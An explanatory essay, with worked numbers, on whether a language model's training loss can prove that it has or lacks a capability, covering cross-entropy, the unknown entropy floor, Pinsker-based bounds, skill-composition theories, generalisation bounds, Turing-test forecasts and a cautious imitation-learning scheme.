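# Can a model's training loss bound its capabilities, and why is it hard to select a mind with chosen capabilities?

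## What do loss, capability and bound mean here?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. In pretraining, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a very large corpus. In post-training, developers then tune the network with worked examples or with reinforcement learning, which adjusts it according to a score for each output. The loss, the number that guides pretraining, measures only how well the network predicts text. Yet networks with a low loss can also translate, do arithmetic and write computer programs, and developers mostly find out which of these abilities a network has by testing it after training.

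Training loss would bound a model's capabilities if a low loss proved that the model has some ability, or if a loss that is still high proved that it lacks one. Selecting a mind with chosen capabilities is hard because developers can pick the architecture, the data and the training objective, but they cannot simply pick a network with exactly the abilities they want from all those that training could produce.

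Much of the interest in both questions comes from dangerous abilities. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, mention designing toxic molecules, helping with new pathogens and writing effective phishing emails. A developer would like to know before a training run, or at least during it, whether such an ability is near, while there is still time to stop or prepare safeguards. The loss is available at every step of the run, whereas tests of a dangerous ability take work to build and cover only what somebody thought of. Harding and Sharadin suggest that for some abilities a good standard test may never exist. The forum post *Grouped Loss may disfavor discontinuous capabilities* describes the concern that the overall loss falls smoothly as models grow while a single capability can jump, so that it may appear in the middle of training without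 warning.

### Cross-entropy loss

Suppose a text begins "At night" and continues "the cat sleeps", and a model gives these last three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, each given the text before it. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three losses are 0.693, 2.303 and 1.609. Their average, 1.535 nats, is the model's cross-entropy loss on the passage. With base-2 logarithms, it would be 2.215 bits. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and infinite if it gave any correct token a probability of zero. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss in nats. Here it is 4.64, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 4.64 equally likely tokens.

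Per-token figures from different model families can't be compared directly, because each family splits text into tokens differently. Taylor and McCoy ran models from five families on the same Wikipedia text. Mixtral 8x7B's tokenizer produced 13.8 percent more tokens than Llama 3's, and smaller tokens are individually easier to predict. Converting Mixtral's result to Llama's token count raised its perplexity by 21.6 percent, from 4.10 to 4.99. Researchers who compare families therefore often divide the total loss by the number of bytes or characters.

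The loss also depends on which text it is averaged over. A network can reach a low loss on its training text by memorising it, so developers also compute the loss on held-out text from the same source. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, note that the training corpus is often so large that the model is trained on each piece only once or a few times, and that the two losses are then almost equal. For such models, "training loss" and "held-out loss" can be used interchangeably. When the data is repeated many times, the two must be distinguished, because the held-out loss better reflects what a model has learned about text in general.

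Reinforcement learning has a different objective. The model writes its own answer, a grader scores it, and training raises the expected score. Nobody can convert this score into an average log probability over human text, so a pretraining loss describes the network before reinforcement learning changed its parameters.

### The floor that nobody can measure

Part of the loss would remain however good the model became. Take a corpus in which a certain sentence ends in "heads" half the time and in "tails" half the time, with nothing earlier in the text to settle which. The best possible predictor gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 nats there. A model that gives 0.8 to "heads" and 0.2 to "tails" has an average loss of 0.916. The difference of 0.223 nats is the model's own fault. Writing p for the probabilities in the data and q for the model's, the general rule is

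expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) = −Σ p(w) ln p(w) is the entropy, the uncertainty in the text itself, and KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) ln [p(w)/q(w)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the data to the model. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Averaged over all contexts, the same split holds for the loss as a whole, and Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write it in this form. Even an omniscient predictor would have a loss above zero, as *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. The KL part, also known as the excess loss, is what more data and larger models can remove.

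Developers observe only the sum. In the coin example, one could count how often each word occurs, but nearly every long passage of real text occurs only once, and a single continuation does not reveal the probabilities behind it. Arora and Goyal conclude that nobody can compute the excess from the corpus alone. Doing so would require knowing how people might have continued each passage.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter of texts. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports that language models give values comparable to those from such guessing games. A model's loss is never below the entropy, so it gives only an upper bound, and the true value may be lower by an unknown amount. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested how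 the loss per character falls as a model receives more context. Shannon had thought his results levelled off at around 100 characters, but on a large collection of web pages the loss of all four models was still falling at about 10,000. This is compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character approaches zero in very long texts, although the loss on poetry did seem to level off.

Another method is to fit a curve to the losses of models of many sizes and read off the floor that the curve approaches. The best-known fit, from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 Chinchilla paper, puts the floor at 1.69 nats per token. This figure depends on the tokenizer, and it equals the entropy only if an unlimited model with unlimited data would learn the language perfectly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, working with web text from August 2026, could only place the floor between 0.260 and 0.334 nats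 per byte. They used 0.317 and call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results. A model with a loss of 0.45 on that text would have an excess of between 0.116 and 0.190 nats per byte.

A theorem that starts from the excess loss therefore needs an input that nobody knows precisely. There are two limited ways around this. First, entropy cannot be negative, so the excess is at most the whole loss, but this bound is usually far too large to be useful. Second, when two models predict the same text, the entropy cancels, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their KL divergences. This shows which model is closer to the data, but not how close either one is.

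### From KL divergence to probabilities

A model's answers usually span many tokens. The KL divergence between the data and the model over whole sequences is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, given the tokens before it. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) writes the KL divergence over T tokens, divided by T, as the per-token cross-entropy minus the per-token entropy. If the cross-entropy exceeds the entropy by 0.01 nats per token, the KL divergence over a thousand tokens is therefore 10 nats.

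Pinsker's inequality translates such figures into probabilities. For any event A, such as "the next word is a verb" or "the answer is correct",

|p(A) − q(A)| ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2),

with the KL divergence in nats. In the coin example the right-hand side is √(0.223/2), or about 0.33, and the true difference between 0.8 and 0.5 is 0.3, so the inequality comes close. Arora and Goyal use it in a version with a right-hand side twice as large. From that version they derive that wherever a model's excess at some point in a text is ε, there is a two-way question about the next word that the model gets wrong with a probability of at most √(2ε).

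For one token with an excess of 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the model's probability of any event is within about 0.07 of the true one. Over the thousand-token passage, the same formula gives a bound of √5, or about 2.24, which is no restriction because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The inequality stops being informative at 2 nats, which a model with this excess per token reaches after 200 tokens. It can therefore give a tight guarantee for a single word and none for an essay or a computer program.

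### What an average hides

Arora and Goyal illustrate how a missing skill shows up in the loss with a sentence about city councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader has no doubt that "they" are the councilmen, so any loss on a question about the pronoun is excess. A model that gives the two groups equal probability has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, on that question. Ambiguous pronouns are common in English, so a model that cannot resolve them has excess loss in many places, which training strongly pushes it to reduce.

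Rare skills lower the average loss much less. Suppose a skill matters on one token in a million and lowers the loss on that token by 5 nats. That multiplies the probability of the right token by about 148, for example from 0.006 to 0.89, but the average loss falls by only 0.000005 nats. A model could get the same reduction by improving its predictions on one token in twenty by 0.0001 nats, perhaps by learning slightly better where commas go. The range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give for the floor, converted at four to five characters per token, is more than fifty thousand times wider than this reduction.

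The task share, written γ, is the fraction of the training distribution made up of a task's inputs, in this case one millionth. A model can still see many examples of a task with a small share. Meta pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smaller models in the study by Scheibner and colleagues, on up to nine trillion tokens, and a millionth of that is nine million. The model can therefore learn the skill without a visible change in the loss curve. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues attribute part of the gap between loss and useful performance to the way average loss treats all tokens as equally important, even though some matter more than others for any given task.

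### What a model does, can do and could do after tuning

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin ask what makes a sentence of the form "model M is able to do X" true. One success is not enough. They imagine a program that ignores its input and draws every token at random. It could produce any correct answer by chance, but hardly anyone would say it has the ability. A failure is also weak evidence of inability, since a model that fails at a bare question may succeed when the prompt contains solved examples or asks for step-by-step working. A success can also be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

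Their definition deals with all three cases. A model is able to do X if, under some background conditions (a prompt, a way of sampling the output and so on), it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", across the relevant range of questions. Their word "tries" implies no intention. An output counts as an attempt at addition if addition is the best explanation of it. One test is to check that the output changes when 23 is replaced by 24, but stays the same when "23 + 34" is replaced by "the sum of 23 and 34".

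Suppose someone gives a model short programs, each with a security flaw, and asks for a review. The model comments on the style of the code and misses the flaws. When told instead to trace the user's input through each program line by line, it finds the flaw in nine programs out of ten, so it can find such flaws even though it does not by default. If no prompt had helped but training on a few hundred worked examples had, we could say only that the model could find flaws after tuning.

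Harding and Sharadin count the tuned network as a new model, so in their view the ability it shows is not strictly the old model's. They add that needing very little tuning is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. A broader definition is more convenient for safety questions, because anyone who has a model's parameters can tune it. In this broader sense, a capability is something a model can do reliably with suitable prompting, tuning or tools, whether or not it does it by default. Finding those conditions is called elicitation.

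Post-training often changes a model's behavior without removing its abilities. Harding and Sharadin give the example of hate speech. After training on human preferences, models produce it in far fewer situations, but suitable prompts and a little further tuning bring it back. Similarly, a system with a content filter may lack an ability that the model inside it retains.

The definition also makes it easier to show a capability than to rule one out. A single set of conditions under which the model succeeds is enough to show it, but ruling it out requires showing that no prompt, tool or tuning would work, including those nobody has tried. The pretraining loss is an average over ordinary text, where most of these conditions never occur.

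### Four claims that sound alike

"Loss determines capability" can mean several things, and addition of two-digit numbers is enough to tell them apart.

A lower bound on capability guarantees a minimum level of performance, such as getting at least 90 percent of arithmetic problems right. One theorem derives lower bounds for classification tasks from the excess loss. An upper bound guarantees that the model cannot exceed some level, such as 20 percent right, under any prompting, tuning or tools. Concluding from a loss curve that a model is still harmless requires an upper bound. A lower bound is not enough, because a model guaranteed to get at least 20 percent right may also get 100 percent right.

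A statistical prediction is weaker than either. If earlier models with a loss near 2 nats got between 60 and 70 percent of the sums right, a developer can reasonably expect the next model with that loss to do about as well. Measured curves of task performance against loss, like those in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), support such predictions. The predictions depend on the next model resembling the earlier ones in its data and training, and one model that scores outside the expected range does not refute them.

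A guarantee for every model with a given loss must hold for all networks with that loss, including those that no ordinary training run would ever reach. If two networks have the same loss and only one can add, that loss guarantees neither that a network can add nor that it can't. Arora and Goyal mention as a known fact that two models with the same cross-entropy can differ somewhat on language tasks. A guarantee about one particular network is easier to imagine. Somebody might prove from its parameters that it cannot add, but the proof would not apply to other networks with the same loss.

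Some limits come from the task and hold for every model, whatever its loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as I(X;Y)/H(Y), where I(X;Y) is the information that the input X carries about the desired output Y, and H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y. The ratio is the share of that uncertainty that the input resolves. A model's output can't carry more information about the desired output than the input did, so no amount of scale can raise a model above this upper bound. The bound does little to rule out dangerous abilities, though. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, for formal proofs and, if any working program counts as correct, for code with a complete specification, so the bound excludes nothing in those tasks.

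### Selecting a mind by its mechanism

In this debate, "mind" means a trained network together with its abilities and tendencies, and the word implies no view on consciousness. Developers ordinarily choose a network by training several, testing their outputs and keeping the one with the best results. Mechanistic selection would instead mean choosing a network by the computation inside it.

The case of BERT, a 2018 language model that Harding and Sharadin discuss, shows why the difference matters. BERT scored highly on standard tests of whether a set of premises entails a conclusion. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that simple rules of thumb largely explained the scores, such as accepting any conclusion whose words mostly appear in the premises. BERT did much worse on examples built to make these rules fail. A developer who had chosen the network for its test score would have got word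 matching and mistaken it for logical inference. To choose mechanistically, the developer would have had to recognise a computation in the parameters that performs inference, distinguish it from the shortcut, and do the same for every other ability they wanted to include or exclude.

Pretraining selects networks by their outputs, because the loss depends only on the probabilities a network produces. Two networks that give the same probabilities on the corpus have the same loss there, even if they compute those probabilities differently and would behave differently on inputs outside the corpus.

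## What does a low loss prove that a model can do?

To prove from a low loss that a model has an ability, one has to show that a model whose next-word probabilities are close to people's will give correct answers. This works best when the next word reveals the answer. After a film review followed by the words "This movie is", people tend to continue with "great" if the review was favourable and "boring" if it was not. A model whose probabilities match theirs has in effect sorted the reviews, although nobody trained it to do so. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) proves a lower bound on capability from this observation.

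### A theorem about sorting texts

The theorem applies to tasks that sort text into two classes, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. Here p*(w|s) is the true probability that word w follows text s, and p(w|s) is the model's probability. A classifier assigns a weight v(w) to every word in the vocabulary and computes the score Σ v(w) p(w|s). If "great" has a positive weight and "boring" a negative one, the classifier labels a review favourable when its score is positive.

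Saunshi and colleagues call a task (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights, none larger than B in absolute size, would solve it with a classification loss of at most τ when applied to the true probabilities. One loss they allow is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score), where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Its average is never smaller than the share of texts that the classifier gets wrong. For any language model with an average excess loss of ε, they prove that the best weights achieve

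classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

The term τ accounts for the uncertainty about the class that remains even with perfect next-word prediction, and it is small if the task is unambiguous. B is roughly 1 divided by the total probability of next words that reveal the class. After "This movie is", B is 1 if such words have all the probability and 10 if they have a tenth of it. This may explain why adding a prompt helps, since without one the next word is more likely to be "The" than an adjective. The task share γ is the largest number such that every text is at least γ times as probable in the pretraining distribution as in the task.

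The proof takes the weights that work for the true probabilities and applies them to the model's probabilities. The hinge loss never changes faster than the score, so the classification loss rises by at most the root mean square change in the score. The average squared change over the task's texts is at most 1/γ times the average over all text, because the task's texts make up at least a fraction γ of all text and squares are never negative. Pinsker's inequality limits the squared change at each text to 2B² times the model's excess loss there. Averaging over the corpus, dividing by γ and taking the square root gives the formula.

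### What the theorem gives in numbers

The most favourable kind of task has τ = 0 and B = 1. If the excess is 0.01 nats and the task makes up the whole distribution (γ = 1), the bound is √0.02, or about 0.14, so the classifier gets at most about 14 percent of the texts wrong. If the task makes up only a thousandth of the distribution, the bound is √20, or about 4.5, which is uninformative because a classifier that always gives a score of zero already has a hinge loss of 1. To get a bound of 0.1 for this task, the excess would have to be 0.000005 nats. Rare indicative words also loosen the bound. With B = 10 and an excess of 0.01 nats, it is 1.4 even when γ = 1.

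The excess of real models is probably much larger than 0.01 nats. In the version of the Chinchilla law that Arora and Goyal use, the excess is 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this is about 0.25 nats. The bound for the most favourable task is then 0.70, which is a weaker guarantee than tossing a coin provides. If the formula holds at larger scales, the excess falls to 0.01 nats at around 3 × 10^14 parameters and 4 × 10^17 tokens.

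The factor 1/γ appears because all the model's errors might fall on the one task. Saunshi and colleagues point out that with a task share of 0.001, a model could have an excess of 1,000ε on the task and none anywhere else. They also prove a stronger version that replaces γ with a coefficient describing how a particular model's errors are spread. If the errors look random and do not depend on the text, this coefficient is close to 1 and the size of the task hardly matters. But computing the coefficient requires the true probabilities, and the resulting guarantee no longer holds for every network with the same loss.

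In practice, models do far better than the worst case. The researchers fitted a classifier to the probabilities that a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigned to about 30 relevant words. The classifier correctly judged the sentiment of 82.6 percent of sentences from film reviews, or 85.4 percent with a prompt. Using only one or two words per class gave 78.7 percent, while tuning the whole network gave 91.4 percent. The assumption that next words reveal the class therefore seems reasonable for sentiment, but the theorem's bound is far too loose to explain the accuracy.

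The theorem also leaves out most of what people want from a language model. No single next word contains a working program, and the model's divergence from human text adds up over hundreds of tokens. Whether repeated attempts would produce a correct program depends on coverage, the probability that the model gives to good answers, which the theorem does not address. The same goes for any long task with many dependent steps. Even some easy classification tasks fall outside the theorem. For example, whether a review has an even number of letters is easy to check but hardly affects the words that follow, so no moderate weights could extract the answer even from the true probabilities of those words. Finally, somebody has to find the right weights, usually with labelled examples, so the theorem guarantees an ability that the model has after elicitation.

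### Skills and their combinations

Arora and Goyal try to infer a much wider range of abilities from the loss. They model language as a collection of text pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long, and a long list of skills that nobody needs to name. For each piece, a random process picks k skills and produces a text that a reader can understand only by using all of them. This gives a graph in which lines connect each piece to the skills it requires. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model understands each piece. The model's competence at a skill is the share of pieces requiring that skill on which it answers correctly.

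Suppose a model fails on a fraction θ of the pieces. Each piece draws its k skills at random, which limits how much these failures can concentrate in a few skills. The theorem bounds the worst case. When θ = 0.05 and k = 8, for at least 80 percent of the skills, the model fails on no more than about 17 percent of the pieces that use the skill. The guarantee improves as k grows, so Arora and Goyal predict that models learn skills more effectively from complex text than from simple text with the same loss.

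The same argument extends to combinations of skills if the pieces are joined in pairs. Each double piece uses 2k random skills, or equivalently k random pairs of skills, and is about twice as likely to contain a failure. If the model's excess loss then halves, the failure rate returns to its original level, and the guarantee for pairs of skills is the same as the earlier one for single skills. Under the fitted law, halving the excess loss takes about ten times as many parameters and tokens. Going from 10 billion to 10 trillion training tokens, with a matching increase in parameters, would halve it three times and so extend the guarantee from single skills to combinations of eight. With 10,000 skills there are 10^32 ordered combinations of eight, so the model can't have seen most of them in training.

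All of this depends on Arora and Goyal's Cloze Sufficiency Assumption, which is that the model's average loss on the comprehension questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text, within a factor such as 1.1. They support it with their √(2ε) limit on the error rate for a two-way question about the next word. When the excess loss ε is 0.01, this limit allows errors 14 percent of the time, but the assumption requires an average question loss of about 0.01. The question in the proof is also artificial, since it asks which of two lists of words contains the next word. Arora and Goyal also allow the comprehension questions to be tailored to the model. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but a good score on tailored questions does not show that the model can answer questions that other people choose.

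A more serious problem is that a model's loss on a question can be far larger than its excess loss per token. If the model cannot resolve a pronoun, as in the councilmen sentence, its loss on a question about that pronoun is 0.69 nats. If it understands everything else in a text of 1,000 tokens, the same confusion adds only 0.0007 nats per token to the excess, a thousandth as much. The two figures agree if the excess is measured per text, but that total also includes all the model's other small errors, so an excess of 0.25 nats per token becomes 250 nats for the text. The theorem guarantees nothing unless the average question loss is below 0.5. With either unit, the guarantee depends on the assumption and not on the loss alone.

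Even if the assumption held, the guarantee would cover most skills without identifying which ones, so a developer who wanted to know about one dangerous skill could not tell whether it was among the 80 percent. Arora and Goyal add that common skills should reach a given level before rare ones, and that their theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls within a specialised area such as mathematics. The theory plausibly explains why combined skills improve soon after single ones, but it does not prove that a given model has any of these skills.

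### From training loss to loss on new text

Both of these theories start from the expected loss over all text that the source could produce, but developers observe the loss on a finite corpus. A generalisation bound connects the two by guaranteeing, with high probability, that the expected loss is at most the training loss plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the number of bits needed to describe the network and shrinks with the amount of data, because few networks have short descriptions and it is unlikely that any of them would fit a large corpus by luck.

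Some earlier bounds treat each document as one observation. Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so these bounds require researchers to compress a model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works with individual tokens instead. It bounds how much the average loss would change if every next token were redrawn while the text before it stayed the same.

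In Finzi and colleagues' worked example, a model has 20 training tokens per parameter, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per parameter after compression. The bound adds a penalty of about 1.8 nats to the training loss. About 1.2 nats of the penalty come from the size of the network's description, and most of the rest comes from mixing in a little random guessing so that no single token can have an unlimited loss. If the training loss is 2 nats, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing at random. This means the model's predictions on its training text are equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, while the guarantee is equivalent to choosing among about 45. Finzi and colleagues also evaluated the bound on Pythia, an open family of models, and found that it became tighter as the models grew.

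*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's loss by counting the features in use inside the network instead of its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, it reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.43. Both bounds are better than guessing, but the GPT-2 bound is only slightly better, and with a smaller sample it rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

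None of these figures is small enough to be useful in the theorem about classification. Subtracting the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats from the guaranteed 3.8 shows that the excess could still be 2.1 nats, which would make the bound on the most favourable task about 2. Finzi and colleagues also point out that their result does not extend to the quality of text that a model generates. In practice, a developer can measure the loss on held-out text, which is far more precise.

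A bound can be much tighter if it starts from results on the task itself. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study models tuned on problems whose answers a program can check. They compress the change from tuning into very few numbers, sometimes only one, so the change has a short description and the penalty is small. Their guaranteed accuracies in mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries are within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracies. These guarantees cover complete written answers, unlike the theorem about next words.

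If evaluators test a finished model on fresh problems, the resulting guarantee doesn't depend on the description length, as Zhu and colleagues show for problems from a new source. Suppose a model solves 900 out of 1,000 problems chosen at random from one source. The standard inequality for such samples then implies, with 95 percent confidence, that the model would solve at least 86 percent of all problems from that source. Such a test proves more about a task than any of the theorems that start from the loss.

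### Does near-perfect prediction require understanding?

An informal argument for a much stronger link is that text records the results of calculation, observation and thought, so a model that predicts it almost perfectly must be able to reproduce the processes that produced it. For example, a text might list large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. The best possible predictor would give the right factors a probability of 1, and it could do this for new numbers only by factoring them. Finzi and colleagues describe a learning process that fits this argument, in which models learn word frequencies and grammar first, then facts and relations, and later deeper patterns. They present it as a useful story rather than a result.

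If the excess loss is exactly zero, the argument is right about what the model can produce. The model's text would have the same distribution as the text in the corpus, so it would factor numbers as reliably as the people and computers that wrote the list. This doesn't show whether the model would "understand" factoring, because different computations can produce the same outputs.

An almost perfect loss doesn't prove that a model has rare skills, because they hardly affect the average. If a 20-digit factor occurs once in a billion tokens, guessing its digits at random adds only about 0.00000005 nats per token to the loss, so a model could be extremely close to perfect and still be unable to factor at all. Low loss is more convincing evidence of abilities that people use in nearly every sentence.

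Predicting a text can also be easier than writing it. During pretraining, a model is always given the correct text up to the current token, so it might predict the last line of a proof from the lines above it without being able to find the proof. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the possibility that good next-token predictors are still poor at planning. However, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that minimising the next-token loss can lead to models whose next k tokens are statistically indistinguishable from real text. This suggests that the training objective does not inherently limit models to short-range patterns. The result is for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers used in most language models. It also concerns what minimising the loss can achieve, and does not guarantee the same for every model below some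 loss.

### How long could a model pass for human?

The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from the research organisation Epoch AI, relies on a more quantitative argument. The argument concerns how much of a model's text a judge would have to read before telling it from human writing, rather than whether the model's predictions are nearly perfect. The forum post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* introduces the term k-performance for output that a trained judge can't distinguish from a person's over a length of k. Using a finite length avoids a problem with an earlier version of the idea, which equated human-level performance with the lowest possible loss and so, the post notes, would seem to require infinite computing power.

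In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu describes the judge's task as a statistical test between two hypotheses, "human" and "machine". An ideal judge knows the probability of each token under both hypotheses and updates the odds after each one. If a person wrote the text, the logarithm of the odds moves towards "human" by an average of ε nats per token, where ε is the model's excess loss. Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The judge therefore needs about 4.6/ε tokens, and halving ε doubles that number.

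With an excess of 0.25 nats, the ideal judge needs only about 18 tokens. Human judges need many more, so Epoch AI multiplies this number by a factor whose median is 53.1, which gives almost 1,000 tokens. At that median, a model would need an excess of about 0.024 nats to pass for human over a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens. But the factor is very uncertain. Epoch AI based it on an internal poll and describes it as perhaps the most subjective parameter in its model. Its 15th and 85th percentiles are 9.84 and 290, for which the same paper would require an excess of 0.0045 and 0.13 nats respectively. Under the fitted law, reaching 0.0045 nats takes more than nine orders of magnitude more computation than reaching 0.13.

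Sempere (2023) argues in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* that if a judge needs several papers to distinguish a model from a talented scientist, the model can do research as well as that scientist. This would follow if the judge were ideal, because an ideal judge could check every proof and would notice if the model's proofs failed more often than the scientist's. But a human reader who does not repeat an experiment may be unable to tell an invented measurement from a real one, so a model could fool that reader without doing sound research. The task share also matters here, since a low average excess loss on web text does not guarantee a low excess loss on scientific papers.

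The argument also works in only one direction. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* acknowledges that a model can be superhuman and still easy to distinguish from a person. The approach therefore gives only an upper limit on how hard it is to train a capable model, and Epoch AI calls this limit soft.

### Better than people at prediction

A model can have a lower loss than people without having their other abilities. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. People did worse than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, both in how often their first guess was right and in perplexity. Yet these models, which were small even in 2022, were far weaker than people at reasoning and at writing long, coherent texts. This old comparison is not evidence about the limits of current systems.

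*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* suggests that the models may have beaten people partly because they store more general knowledge than any person does. That would explain the result even if the models were no good at anything else. The comparison also raises a problem for the assumption behind the skill theory. People in the experiment had a higher loss than the models, and therefore a higher excess loss, yet the theory treats people as able to answer the comprehension questions with certainty. At least when the predictor is a person, then, loss on the questions can be low even when excess loss is not.

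A model's loss can fall without the model getting better at a given task, perhaps partly because much of what it learns to predict is of no use for that task. The essay *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* gives chess as an example. A model trained on all recorded games learns to play well, but it also learns to play badly and to favour whichever openings were popular in a given decade. The games take up several gigabytes, while the chess engine Stockfish fits into 3 or 4 megabytes. The essay infers that winning strategy is less than a thousandth of the information in the data. This comparison is rough, because a collection of games is a different kind of thing from a program that plays chess, and a predictor does not have to store every game. Still, a drop in loss may well come from better predictions of weak players' mistakes.

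The essay then concludes that models trained this way will never become superintelligent. That does not follow, because a network that learns many useless patterns can learn the useful ones too. A commenter objects that models have solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing out their reasoning. The author replies that similar problems may have been in the training data.

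In the chess example, a perfect predictor of recorded games would play at the level of whichever player the preceding text suggested, and imitation could guarantee nothing better. If the text named a grandmaster, the predictor would choose each move as often as grandmasters do, including their mistakes. If the corpus contained only amateur games, even an excess loss of zero would guarantee no more than amateur play.

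## Can a loss value prove that a model cannot do something?

A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs an upper bound on capability. Pretraining seems to offer one, because it teaches a model to imitate its corpus. If something never happens in the corpus, a model that imitates the corpus closely enough will rarely do it, and the KL divergence between the two limits how often.

### Events that never occur in the data

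Let A be an event that has a probability of zero in the data, for example that a text contains a command to wipe a certain server's disk. Let D be the KL divergence from the data to the model over the whole text. Suppose we record only whether A happened and ignore everything else in the text. Discarding information can never increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between these yes-or-no records is at most D. The data give "A did not happen" a probability of 1 and the model gives it 1 − q(A), so the divergence between the records is −ln(1 − q(A)). It follows that

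q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−D).

No better bound follows from D alone, because a model that copies the data perfectly with probability e^(−D) and otherwise produces A has a KL divergence of exactly D.

The divergence adds up over tokens, so an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token gives D = 0.1 for a text of 10 tokens. The model then produces A with a probability of at most 0.095, whereas Pinsker's inequality would give a weaker bound of 0.22. The bound rises to 0.63 for 100 tokens and to 0.99995 for 1,000 tokens, which rules out almost nothing. A bound of one in a million for 1,000 tokens would require an excess loss of no more than a billionth of a nat per token.

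Even a small bound applies only to prompts as they occur in the corpus. If a task's prompts make up a share γ of the data, D/γ replaces D, just as the theorem about sorting texts divides the excess loss by γ. For a ten-token answer to prompts that make up a thousandth of the data, the exponent becomes 100 and the bound is practically 1. There is no bound for prompts that never occur in the corpus, and people who want to misuse a model can write such prompts.

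The bound also concerns only what the model does by default. If the probability of A is 0.095 on a single attempt, someone who draws 50 independent samples has a 99.3 percent chance of getting A at least once. Tuning can also make a rare behaviour common, and the loss measured before tuning does not bound what the tuned network does.

Finally, nobody knows D, because it depends on the entropy of the text. If the excess is between 0.116 and 0.190 nats per byte, as in the earlier example with web text, the bound over ten bytes is between 0.69 and 0.85. The developer must also know that A has zero probability in the source of the data, and A's absence from a finite corpus does not prove this. For many dangerous abilities, zero probability is implausible, because people have already written working malware and accurate descriptions of poisons.

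### An imitator that asks for help

A different imitation method allows a much stronger guarantee. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps a set of hypotheses about how a demonstrator, such as a person, chooses actions. It weights each hypothesis by its prior plausibility and by how well it has predicted the demonstrator so far. At every step, the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted hypotheses assigns to it. With the remaining probability, the demonstrator chooses the action instead.

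Suppose an imitator has two leading hypotheses about how a demonstrator chooses between two actions. One hypothesis gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If one of the hypotheses is correct, the imitator on its own never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so it gives zero probability to anything the demonstrator would never do.

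A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all hypotheses ranked above it, where α is a parameter. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, it stays among the leaders forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The imitator asks less and less often, because the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, is finite.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's choices and used α = 10^(−14). About three eighths of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or for about 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

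The guarantee is much weaker for events that the demonstrator rarely causes than for events it never causes. The proven limit approaches zero as the demonstrator's probability does, but extremely slowly. With the travel agent's values and equal starting weights, the formula gives no restriction, even for a single step, unless the demonstrator's probability is below about e^(−6 × 10^16).

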